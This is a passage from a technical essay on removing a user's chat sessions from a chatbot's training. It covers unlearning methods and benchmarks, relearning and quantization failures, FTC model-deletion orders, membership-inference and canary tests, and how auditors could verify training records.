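2. **Isolate.** Train a separate model on each shard, and pass nothing between the models.
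3. **Slice.** Within each shard, add the data in steps, and save the weights before each step.
4. **Aggregate.** Answer each query by letting all the models vote, or by averaging their predictions.

To delete a session, the company finds its shard, restores the weights saved before training on the session's slice, and retrains that shard's model from there without the session. With a million sessions in 20 equal shards, each model has trained on 50,000 sessions, so one deletion means retraining about a twentieth of the system. Slicing saves more work when the session is in a later slice. With 50 slices per shard, deleting a session from the last slice takes about 1/25 as much work as retraining the shard's model from scratch.

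The saving shrinks when the company handles several requests together. Eight random deletions affect about 7 of the 20 shards on average ($20(1-0.95^8)$), and 39 affect about 17. In tests with 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 deletions from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from a set of house-number photos. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of images, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by 19 points because each model was trained on too little data. Starting from a pretrained model greatly reduced this loss of accuracy.

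Sharding stops helping once a batch contains about three times as many requests as there are shards, or 60 requests for the 20 shards here. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users would probably receive more than that in a day. The company should keep each user's sessions in one shard. If it scattered the mathematician's thirty sessions across the shards at random, removing them would mean retraining about 16 of the 20 models.

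This design suits large chatbots poorly. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that an existing model trained another way, such as Llama 3 405B, can't be converted to it. A company that started over would have to run twenty models for every token. It would also lose much of what it learned from rare sessions, because if only one model was trained on the change of variables, the other nineteen will usually outvote it. The company might reduce the computation by training one base model without any sessions and adding a small adapter for each shard.

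### Changing the finished model

Approximate methods adjust the trained model's weights instead of retraining it. They use a forget set of text to remove and usually a retain set of text the model should still handle well.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the model's loss on the forget set, the text it should forget. The update is $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, and each step makes that text less likely. Because the loss has no upper limit, the method keeps raising it long after the text has become improbable, which can ruin the model. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) uses a bounded objective instead, which largely preserved the model's other abilities.

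Negative preference optimization (NPO) borrows from training on preferences. It treats the forget text $x$ as a rejected reply, with no preferred reply to set against it, and minimizes

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{orig}}(x)}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's probability and $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1. At the start, the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. By the time the text is ten billion times less likely than before, the push has dropped to about 18% of that, so the damage builds up more slowly.

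A third family edits internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes from a text. The best-known method, RMU, picks one layer and minimizes

$$\lVert h_\theta(x_f) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h_\theta(x_r) - h_{\text{orig}}(x_r)\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the layer's output, $x_f$ is forget text, $x_r$ is retain text, $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The later layers then receive something close to noise on forget text and nearly the same input as before on other text.

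All these methods need the text they are supposed to remove. If a company has already deleted the mathematician's chat, it has nothing to put in the forget set. If it has cut the link between the chat and the user's ID, as Anthropic does, it may still have the text but no easy way to find it.

### Two benchmarks

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests forgetting with facts that no model could already know. It uses 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. "Forget quality" measures how closely the resulting model resembles one trained only on the remaining authors. "Model utility" measures how well the resulting model still answers questions about the remaining authors, real writers and the world in general.

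None of the methods Maini and colleagues tried was effective. Later that year, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 out of 1 for two forgotten authors. TOFU has since become the de facto testbed, according to *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025), and recent methods do very well on it. *BLADE* (2026) compares eight of them on a 3-billion-parameter model that has to forget two authors, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge. On a leakage scale from 0 (none) to 2, the paper's new method scored 0.01, the next best 0.62, NPO 1.23 and RMU 1.59. The new method's overall score, which also counts the quality of its other answers, was 0.97 out of 1.

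These results are progress on an easy version of the problem. The models learn the invented facts in a short fine-tuning run just before they have to forget them, and those facts are separate from everything else the models learned. By contrast, a proof idea from a user's chat is tied to the mathematics around it, and a company may be asked to remove it several training stages after the model learned it.

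In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on real text, either news articles or the Harry Potter books. They tested whether the unlearned model still recited the text or answered questions about it, and whether a membership test could still detect that the model had trained on it. They also tested whether the model kept its other abilities, including after larger or repeated unlearning requests. The table shows some of the news results, scored out of 100 by word overlap with the correct text.

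| Model | Reciting the forgotten articles | Answering questions about them | Answering questions about other articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO, plus ordinary training on other articles | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| NPO, plus a penalty for changed predictions | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 |

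A good method should match the retrained model, which still scores above zero because it can guess some words. Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO made the model forget the articles only by destroying it. When NPO was combined with ordinary training on other articles, the model almost completely stopped reciting the articles it was meant to forget but still answered most of the questions about them, so a company that tested only recitation would wrongly report success.

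The same version also failed the membership test, because unlearning had made the articles so improbable to the model that they stood out from articles it had never seen. Judging by the reported figures, the test separated the two groups almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on the retrained model. An unlearned model can therefore reveal that someone asked the company to remove a text.

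The methods damaged related knowledge more in the Harry Potter test, where the model was meant to forget the books but retain a fan encyclopedia about the same stories. The original model scored 66.9 on the encyclopedia and the retrained model scored 74.5. Every method that reduced knowledge of the books to the retrained model's level left the model with a score below 45 on the encyclopedia. By analogy, removing the mathematician's lemma might make the model worse at inequalities in general.

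Lee and colleagues also split 3.3 million tokens of news into four parts and removed them from a model one after another. With each method they tested this way, the model became less useful as the requests accumulated. Newer methods may hold up better, but a chatbot company would get far more than four requests. European law generally gives it about a month to act on each one, so it couldn't save them up indefinitely.

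### Forgotten text that comes back

Unlearned models usually relearn a text much faster than they learned it the first time. If unlearning had returned them to their state before they saw the text, relearning would take just as long. On TOFU, *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trained unlearned models on the forgotten facts again. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO recovered the facts rapidly, as did models trained to answer "I don't know". The paper's new method resisted relearning better, but not as well as retraining a model without the facts. The strong method in *BLADE* also weakened after a single training pass over the forgotten facts.

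*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a similar attack on versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had unlearned hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. Brief training raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 27 percentage points for the version unlearned with RMU and by 30 for one unlearned with a variant of RMU. Some other versions recovered very little, but the tests showed that unlearning had left them too damaged to work, rather than resistant to the attack.

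A rival who already had the chat would have no need to recover it from the model, so retraining a model on the text it was made to forget mainly shows that traces remain in the weights. The practical danger is that training on other data might revive those traces. In Zhang and Mireshghallah's experiments, training on trivia questions made email addresses easier to recover, though those models had never gone through unlearning.

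Forgotten text can also return without any training. Companies often quantize a model, rounding its weights to fewer bits so that it costs less to run. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) applied gradient ascent, with a penalty for changed predictions, to a model trained on the Harry Potter books. The model had 13% of its original knowledge of the books before quantization and about 89% after.

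*QUAIL* (2026) explains why. With $N$ bits, quantization divides the range of the weights into steps of width

$$\Delta = \frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{2^N}$$

and rounds each weight to the nearest step. Suppose the weights run from −1 to 1, and unlearning moved one of them from 0.300 to 0.304. With 4 bits, $\Delta$ is 0.125 and both values round to 0.25, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, $\Delta$ is about 0.008, and these two values round to different steps. Unlearning methods change the weights only slightly in order to protect the model's other abilities, and that leaves their work easy to erase.

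Newer methods address both attacks. *KUDA* (2026) describes a method that works on representations, and its forgetting held up under 8-bit and 4-bit quantization on MUSE and on the hazardous-knowledge questions, though the models lost some general ability at 4 bits. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that relearning works quickly because existing methods mainly change the few directions along which representations vary most, and further training easily restores those. Its method changes the minor directions instead, and the resulting models recovered significantly less of the forgotten knowledge while keeping their other skills.

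A company can guard against the quantization problem by testing the compressed model that users will get. Relearning is harder to rule out because nobody can test every kind of later training.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

These failures are less surprising if the methods never removed the information. Bogen and colleagues, researchers in machine learning, law and policy, argue that "unlearning" now covers two goals. One is removal, which leaves the data with no effect on the model's weights, and the other is suppression, which makes the system unlikely to output certain content, whatever its weights contain. They class most unlearning methods for generative AI as suppression and compare them to the training that teaches a chatbot to behave well.

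Szep and colleagues trained models on hospital records and other sensitive documents, then used an unlearning method that lowers the scores of chosen names. It reduced leaks about as reliably as any method they tried. But they tested different names from the ones they unlearned, so the method can't have worked by removing the tested names one at a time. It seems to have made the models less likely to produce names in general, which might satisfy a hospital but isn't the same as deleting the names.

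Removing information from the training data doesn't guarantee that a model won't output it, either. A model retrained without somebody's phone number can still produce it by chance, and one retrained without a patient's file might infer the illness from similar patients and a few details in the prompt. Bogen and colleagues also mention CommonCanvas, an image model that can draw Mickey Mouse even though its only training pictures of him were personal photographs. Removing every picture that might help it do so would remove far more than anyone asked for.

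They conclude that unlearning can support some legal aims but is unlikely ever to deliver full compliance. That seems right for people who want a chatbot never to mention something, such as a home address. The mathematician's complaint is narrower, and removing what the model learned from the session would resolve it, because the session could no longer be the source of the idea. Suppression would only make the model refuse to give the idea, and a rephrased question might get around that refusal. If the refusal held, it would also stop the model from using an idea it could have found by itself.

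Even if the company retrains the model, it still has to decide what counts as the mathematician's data. If it removed the thirty sessions but kept a coauthor's, the idea would remain in the training data. It could remove every session on the inequality, but that would also remove other people's work.

### Following every copy

The decision is harder because a session can affect more than the chatbot trained on it. By the time the mathematician complains, the session may also have influenced a reward model, a set of synthetic exercises and a later chatbot, and removing it from the old chatbot does not change any of these.

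Exact unlearning would mean repeating, in order, every step that used the session. The company would retrain the reward model, replace the exercises, train the chatbot again with the new scores, and then do the same for each successor. Bourtoule and colleagues faced a small version of this problem when they considered training another model to decide how much weight to give each shard's model. They rejected the idea partly because the company might then have to retrain that model too whenever someone withdrew data.

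Memory files need the same care, although they are ordinary stored text. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues planted random codes in users' chat histories and let an AI agent keep notes on the chats. Notes that recorded only key facts exposed fewer codes than full transcripts did. With Gemma 3 12B, the share of codes an attacker could extract by questioning the agent fell from 73% to 29%, while the share of correct answers about the user fell only from 57% to 52%.

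But the notes also contained a copy of the code. In a smaller test with 50 histories, Chen and colleagues deleted the code from the original transcript and left the notes unchanged. They still recovered it in 21% of cases with Gemma and 22% with GPT-4o-mini, about the same as with no deletion. They never recovered it when they rewrote the notes from the cleaned transcript, purged the code from every copy, or replaced it with a "redacted" marker.

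So deletion works in a memory system if it reaches every copy. But Chen and colleagues checked only for the exact codes, and a search for the original wording could miss a note saying that the user "proves the inequality with a change of variables." They acknowledge this limit. They also did not test caches or the numerical indexes that such systems use for search.

### Orders to destroy models

The bluntest remedy is to delete the model, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has required this in several settlements. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a critical legal study, dates its first use to 2019.

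In one early case, the FTC alleged that Everalbum, the maker of a photo app called Ever, had turned on face recognition without asking most of its users, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts despite promising to delete them. The final settlement in 2021 required the company to delete those photos and the models it had built with users' pictures. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) quote the order as covering models developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information. The law firm Mintz (2024) cites Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter's reasoning that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or any algorithm built with it.

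Destroying a model certainly removes a session from it, and no one has to find where the session's effects ended up. For a chatbot, though, it would also discard what the company learned from everyone else. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and lawyers still debate how this applies to models. Bogen and colleagues consider it extreme to read the law as meaning that one person's request could force a company to erase a whole model.

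Data-deletion remedies have fallen out of favor in the United States. They were common under the former FTC chair Lina Khan, according to Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*. On March 30, 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see such deletions as "the more extreme measures", though all options remained available. The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement required no payment or deletion. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy didn't require deletion either.

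Clarifai deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos and the face-recognition models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, and the company certified the deletion on April 7, about twelve years after it received the photos.

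The FTC is also reviewing its past orders under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the first order it withdrew, against a seller of AI writing tools, but that order had not required the company to delete a model. The legal basis for deletion orders may also be open to challenge. In an older analysis, the lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel noted that most FTC cases end in settlements, which can include remedies the agency might not win in court.

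An order of this kind requires that the company broke the law, for example by training on chats after a user opted out. The mathematician left the training setting on, so the FTC would probably have no case unless the company misdescribed what the setting did.

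## Tests a user can run from outside

Any complaint would also need evidence that the company trained on the chat. The mathematician could ask the chatbot, but its answer would be worthless as evidence because a model's weights contain no list of its training texts. The usual outside test is membership inference, which checks whether the model's loss on the text is unusually low.

### Comparing losses

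The simplest version of the test flags the mathematician's message as training data if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. This mostly picks out predictable text, because a message full of stock phrases has a low loss on any model, and an unusual one may have a high loss even after the model has trained on it. The tester needs to know what the loss would have been if the model had not trained on the message.

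LiRA (short for likelihood ratio attack) estimates this by training many reference models, some with the message and some without. It fits a bell curve to the losses in each group and asks which curve better explains the real model's loss $\ell$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{trained on the message})}{p(\ell \mid \text{not trained on it})}$$

Suppose the reference models' loss per token on the message averages 2.8 if they trained on it and 3.0 if they didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the real model's loss is 2.75, $\Lambda$ is $e^3$, which means a loss of 2.75 is about 20 times as likely if the model trained on the message. But no user can train the reference models needed to test ChatGPT this way. Reliable results typically take dozens of them, trained under matched conditions, according to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026).

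A test's true positive rate is the share of training texts it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of other texts it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both. Researchers often summarize the trade-off as the AUC, the probability that the test rates a random training text as more likely to be training data than a random other text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

### How well the tests work

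Tests that don't require training new models barely work on pretraining data. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five such tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters, and the AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code. The models had seen each text only about once, among a huge number of others, and the training texts overlapped with other texts. In medical papers outside the training data, 41% of the seven-word sequences also appeared in it.

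*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirms this with a cleaner comparison. It used models saved partway through training and compared texts they had already trained on with texts that came later in the same shuffled order. On models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six published tests for telling the two groups apart had an AUC significantly above chance.

LiRA does better but takes far more computation. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters. When models trained once on a typical amount of data, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70. For one small model, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when the model trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. For many individual texts, changing the random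 seed that set the order of training could reverse LiRA's conclusion about whether the model had trained on them.

Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA flagged most strongly, 713 were training texts, compared with about 500 expected by chance. Yet an attacker would have needed about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of them. The mathematician would therefore learn little from a positive result about whether a rival could extract the message from the model.

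A low average can also hide people who are easy to detect. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite an audit of medical imaging models in which detection barely beat chance overall but was almost perfect for some patients, often those from under-represented groups. An unpublished proof is unusual text, so the mathematician may be easier to detect than the average user.

The tests work much better on fine-tuning data, which is closer to how sessions enter a model. Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, trained a small detector instead of designing a formula by hand. They fine-tuned ten public models on three collections of text, so they knew which texts each model had trained on. The detector learned to identify those texts from how fine-tuning had changed the model's predictions at each token. On seven similar models not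 used to train it, the detector had an AUC of 0.91 and found 37.5% of the fine-tuning texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

Even at a 1% false positive rate, most flags can be false alarms. Suppose a company trained on 100 of 10,000 chats. At these rates, the detector would flag about 37 of the 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so only 27% of the flagged chats would be training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that the share of flags that are correct drops well below its near-perfect reported level when models are well trained and few of the candidate texts were used in training.

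### Comparing texts from different dates

Some published results look far better because the researchers compared old texts with new ones. A popular benchmark, WikiMIA, treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training data and articles from after the start of 2023 as unseen. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.97 on it for a program that checked only which words each text contained and never used the model. Old and new articles mention different events, so a test can tell them apart without detecting any trace of training.

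*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether a text was in a model's training data that needs only the model's written replies. The test gives the model the first half of the text, collects 50 continuations, and measures how much they overlap with the real second half. The results for GPT-4o depended heavily on which articles were compared. The AUC was 0.83 on old and new Wikipedia articles, but it fell to 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, on old and new versions of the same articles.

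Differences other than dates can also confound the test. The same study reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.86 on the fine-tuning data of TÜLU, a family of open models. But the unseen texts came from data sets that TÜLU's makers chose not to use, so part of the score may reflect differences between the data sets.

A user could easily make this mistake. Thom, who switched off training on June 29, might compare a model's loss on his chats from before and after that date. But his research would have moved on, and that alone could make the later chats harder to predict.

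### Why a low loss is not proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that better tests won't solve the problem. To convince a judge, the mathematician must show that the test would rarely flag the message if the company had not trained on it. With $A(D \setminus \{s\})$ again standing for the models that training without session $s$ could produce, the false positive rate is

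$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{s\})}[\text{the test flags } s \text{ on model } f]$$

An outsider can't calculate this, because it would require retraining the company's model without the session, on data the outsider has never seen.

Testing the same model on other texts doesn't establish the false positive rate for a particular text either. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that half of all such models would predict very well without training on it, while every other unseen text has a high loss. The test would have a false positive rate of 50% for that text, but checking it on the others would give an estimate of zero. Choosing texts from just before and after the model's cutoff date reduces the differences between them, but it doesn't solve this problem and works only for texts from around that date.

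A user could also compare the published version of a text with drafts its author never released. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been just as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained without the books would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about him. Its lower loss on that version would come from the books' influence on other texts.

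This last objection is weaker for a private chat, which nobody else has read. But it gets stronger once the mathematician gives a talk on the proof or a coauthor types it into another account. The message the mathematician sent may also be more polished than the drafts, and so easier to predict.

A suspicious result can be a reason to ask the company questions even if it isn't proof. But without a known false positive rate, the company can always reply that the message happened to be easy for its model to predict.

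### Planting a random string

The mathematician can get a known error rate by planning ahead. Before the chat, they write down 100 made-up names for the lemma, pick one at random, and use only that one. When a new model comes out, they rank all 100 by how likely the model finds them. If the model did not depend on the choice, the chosen name is equally likely to land anywhere in the list. With $N$ candidates, the chance that it lands in the top $k$ is therefore at most

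$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

A name drawn at random from 100 has a 0.01 probability of ranking first by luck. If the mathematician independently draws one name for each of three chats, the probability that all three rank first by luck is $0.01^3$, or one in a million. A single draw from a billion nine-digit numbers can be just as convincing, since the probability that the number ranks in the top thousand by luck is also one in a million.

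This test uses the same ranking as the exposure measure for planted secrets. The names don't have to be equally probable under the model. Even if the model gives one a much higher probability than the rest, the mathematician had only a 1% chance of drawing it. The names can therefore sound natural, which helps them get past filters.

The mathematician has to fix the rules in advance, for example by giving a colleague a sealed copy of the list, the draw and the planned test. With three names planted, the chance that at least one comes first by luck is about 3%. Trying one name on ten successive models could raise the chance of a false alarm to as much as 10%.

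The name must also stay out of everything else the model could read. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) planted unique strings on websites and tried to get chatbots to repeat them, with separate questions for live web retrieval and for other sources. The mathematician should rule out retrieval by testing from a fresh account with web search and memory files switched off.

The bigger weakness is that the company might train on the chat without leaving a detectable trace of the name in the model. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), researchers hid invented sequences in books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They could detect the sequences with an AUC of 0.75, but only when the sequences were long and repeated many times, up to 1,000 in a book. A model can memorize text from far fewer copies during fine-tuning, but the experiments with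 planted codes suggest that it may not memorize a name that the reply only copies from the user's message.

Filters also remove some planted strings. Shilov and colleagues warn that companies may remove repeated strings as duplicates and odd-looking ones as low-quality text, so they suggest planting slightly different versions of a string that resemble ordinary writing. A privacy filter might also delete a nine-digit number because it looks like an account number.

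Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. If a short, unrelated prompt makes the model produce a long and unusual passage word for word, chance is not a credible explanation. An author can also watermark a text by favoring a secret, randomly chosen set of words, and later check whether a model uses those words more often than expected. Researchers have detected this effect when watermarked text made up 5% of the training data, far more than one user could supply.

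All of these tests except extraction require preparation in advance, so they can't help people like Buckmaster or Thom, who became suspicious only afterward.

### Planting a habit

Checking whether a model can recite a particular string is a poor test for reinforcement learning, which changes how a model behaves more than which texts it can recite. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) designed a test for whether a company uses uploaded documents in this kind of training. The tester puts a rare marker in some documents, gets the chatbot to include an odd pattern, such as a certain row of emojis, in its replies, and rates those replies highly. If the company trains on the documents together with the ratings, the model may come to favor the pattern whenever it sees the marker.

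One simulation covered 100 training runs, half with the documents and half without. When the planted chats made up 1% of the data, the test detected 67% of the runs that used the documents and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. The detection rate is highly uncertain, with a range of 33% to 77%.

An individual could hardly supply 1% of the training chats. That would be 300 chats in a training set of 30,000 but 100,000 in one of 10 million, and all of them would have to pass the company's filters. Chen and colleagues also set the threshold using simulated companies that obeyed the rules, and an outsider has no such comparison for a real company. The tester could get around this by drawing the pattern at random from a list and ranking it against the rest, as with the lemma's name.

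### Pooling one person's texts

User inference asks whether a model trained on anything from a particular person. This suits the mathematician, who spread the proof over thirty sessions and may not have kept exact copies. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, take $m$ texts by the same person, which need not be in the training data, and average how much more likely each is under the fine-tuned model than under a reference model:

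$$\hat T = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{p_\theta(x^{(i)})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^{(i)})}$$

A high average suggests that the model has learned something about this person's writing style or subjects. The researchers fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on three collections. The AUC was 0.88 for senders of Enron emails, 0.66 for news sites and 0.56 for Reddit users. The Enron collection had only 136 senders, so each supplied a large share of the data, and emails contain names and signatures that identify the sender.

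Detection improves with more text. For news sites, the AUC rose from 0.62 with one article to 0.68 with 50. Repeated phrases also make a user easier to detect. When the researchers added the same ten tokens to everything from a Reddit user, the AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.65. A mathematician who always writes "by the usual folding trick" would be easier to detect for the same reason. With differential privacy applied to each email at $\varepsilon = 2$, the AUC for detecting senders was still 0.65.

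These results probably overstate what a user could learn about a chatbot. In a news experiment with planted phrases, the AUC fell from 0.77 to almost chance when each site supplied 5 articles instead of 100. Thirty sessions among millions would be a much smaller share of the training data than any Enron sender's emails were. The test could also come out positive because of the mathematician's published papers, or chats by a student who writes in the same style. Like the tests for a single text, it has no known false positive rate for a real company's model.

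### What hosted chatbots hide

Most of these methods need the probability that the model gives to a chosen text, but a chatbot's web page shows only the reply. Chen and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Google's programming interfaces can return token probabilities, though this varies by model and may change. Ilić and colleagues' detector needs scores for every possible next token, from both the current model and the version before fine-tuning. Ordinary users can't get the version of ChatGPT from just before it trained on users' sessions.

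The ranking test can work without probabilities. The mathematician could describe the lemma, ask the model thousands of times what it is called, and count how often each of the 100 names appears. If none appears, all 100 are tied and the test is inconclusive. A filter that blocks memorized text can produce the same result even if the model has retained the name.

The name would also be missing if the company trained on a synthetic exercise instead of the chat. And a company may update a chatbot without renaming it, or withdraw it before anyone can repeat the test.

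### Text, ideas and negative results

Even an ideal membership test would answer a narrower question than the mathematician's. Duan and colleagues took passages from the training data and replaced 5% of the tokens with similar ones. They set two tests to flag 10% of texts outside the training data. The tests flagged only 2% to 8% of the edited passages, so light editing made training passages less likely to be flagged than texts the model was never trained on, even though most of the content remained.

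Tests can also give false positives. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often flag examples that only resemble something in the training data. A positive result for the mathematician's message could therefore come from a coauthor's chat about the same lemma.

Making a random choice within the mathematics might work better. Suppose the change of variables works with any exponent between 2 and 3, and the mathematician picks 2.37 at random from 100 values. A later model that had not learned from the chat would have at most a 1% chance of using exactly 2.37, so a match would be evidence of learning even if the proof shared no sentence with the chat. None of these studies tried this. The test would miss a model that had learned the idea but used a rounder number.

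How much a negative result should change a user's estimate depends on how often the test detects training that took place. If the mathematician thinks there is a 50% chance that the company trained on the chat, and a test with the same error rates as Ilić and colleagues' detector finds nothing, the chance falls only to 39%. A negative result from one of the tests for pretraining data that perform close to chance would barely change the estimate.

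Planting names in two accounts would make a negative result more informative. The mathematician could allow training in one account, refuse it in the other, and have similar chats in both. If many names from the first account ranked near the top in a later model and those from the second did not, that would be evidence that the company had respected the refusal. If neither set stood out, the mathematician would know only that the test had detected nothing, even where the company was free to train.

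## What an auditor with inside access could verify

An auditor inside the company avoids most of the obstacles that stop a user. With access to the logs, training data and saved weights, the auditor could search for the mathematician's session directly and question the model without any filters. How much the auditor could establish depends on the company's claim. The auditor would check "We did not use this session" against the company's records. "We used it, but nobody can extract it", "training met this differential privacy bound" and "we deleted it" need other kinds of evidence, and some of these claims can be refuted but never fully confirmed.

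### Records of what went into a model

A training record is a log of which data, in which form, was used to train a model and its predecessors. It has to cover every route by which data enters training, including the feedback and flagged chats that Anthropic's *model training notice* lists alongside chats from users who opted in.

An auditor can settle some cases from dates, without any search. If a company stopped collecting data for a model and its predecessors on July 1, those models can't have been trained on a session from August. An auditor could check OpenAI's denial about Buckmaster's last two months of prompts this way. But a company could write a false date into its log afterwards, so the auditor needs a record that the company fixed in advance.

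A company can use hashes to prove which examples are on its list of training data. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one comma in the file changes the whole fingerprint. Before training, the company hashes every example, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one hash is left, which it publishes. It can't alter any example later without changing that final hash. With a billion examples, it takes only about 30 hashes ($\log_2 10^9 \approx 30$) to prove that a given example is on the list. If the list is sorted, the company can also prove that an example is missing by revealing the two adjacent entries it would fall between.

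However, a missing hash shows only that the exact file is not in the training data. If the company removed the mathematician's name or changed the line breaks before training, the hash of the original chat will not be on the list, even though the data contains the proof.

With a searchable index of the training data, an auditor could check whether a model's replies repeat text from it. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes a reply from one of the institute's OLMo models and finds passages that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual ones and shows documents that contain them. The index covers about 4.6 trillion tokens, and a search takes roughly five seconds. OLMo's training data is public, but a company could build the same kind of index for private data and let only an auditor use it. The tool's makers warn that a match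 does not show that the document caused the reply.

The lack of a match proves even less. Suppose the mathematician wrote "put $u = x^2 - y$ and the cross terms vanish", and a model turned this into an exercise that begins "Substitute $w = a^2 - b$ to eliminate the mixed terms". The two sentences contain the same idea but share no long run of words. A search by meaning would find more, as it did for Barbero and colleagues. But it would also return textbook exercises that resemble the lemma by chance, and a specialist would have to read them.

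The better approach is to record where each item came from. During the Navier–Stokes dispute, Popular AI asked whether anyone could audit the path of an idea into a model. That path can run through synthetic exercises and older models. If every exercise, rating and practice task is labeled with the identifiers of the sessions used to produce it, and every model with the identifiers of its data and parent models, the auditor can follow the links forward from a session. If no links are missing and no chain of them leads from the session to a given model, the company didn't use the session in that model.

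De-identification can stop an audit at the first step, finding a particular user's chat, because the company no longer knows which chats are whose. The company could give each session a random receipt number that only the user keeps. The mathematician could then give the number to an auditor without revealing to the company's staff whose chat it was.

### Why the weights cannot confirm the record

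A complete record is of little use if it describes a different training run from the one that took place. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) shows why an auditor can't, in general, rule this out by checking the record against the finished weights.

Each training step moves the weights by the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have the same average. In a model with a single weight, two examples with gradients of 1 and 5 move the weight as far as two others with gradients of 2 and 4, because both pairs average 3. A company that trained on the first pair could write the second pair in its log, and anyone who repeated the step from the log would get the right weight. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. For small image classifiers, they searched through many batches that left out a chosen example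 and picked the one with the closest average gradient. The remaining error was small enough to pass for the ordinary numerical differences between two runs of the same training.

The same weights can match both a training log that contains the session and one that doesn't. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can't prove unlearning by showing its model, and can only show that it followed a procedure designed for auditing.

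Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues (2023) dispute how effective forging is. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* gives conditions under which no other batch could produce exactly the same step, and these conditions held at every checkpoint they examined. Small errors also grew during later training until the final models clearly differed. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much error an auditor should tolerate. An auditor who tolerates too little would fail honest companies, because large runs on many processors rarely repeat exactly. Forging also seems harder for an unusual session, such as one containing an unpublished change of variables, because few other examples would push the weights in the same direction, but the experiments did not test this.

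### Proofs of training

The obvious defense is to stop the company from choosing its batches after the fact. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a protocol for this, which they tested on language models as small as GPT-2:

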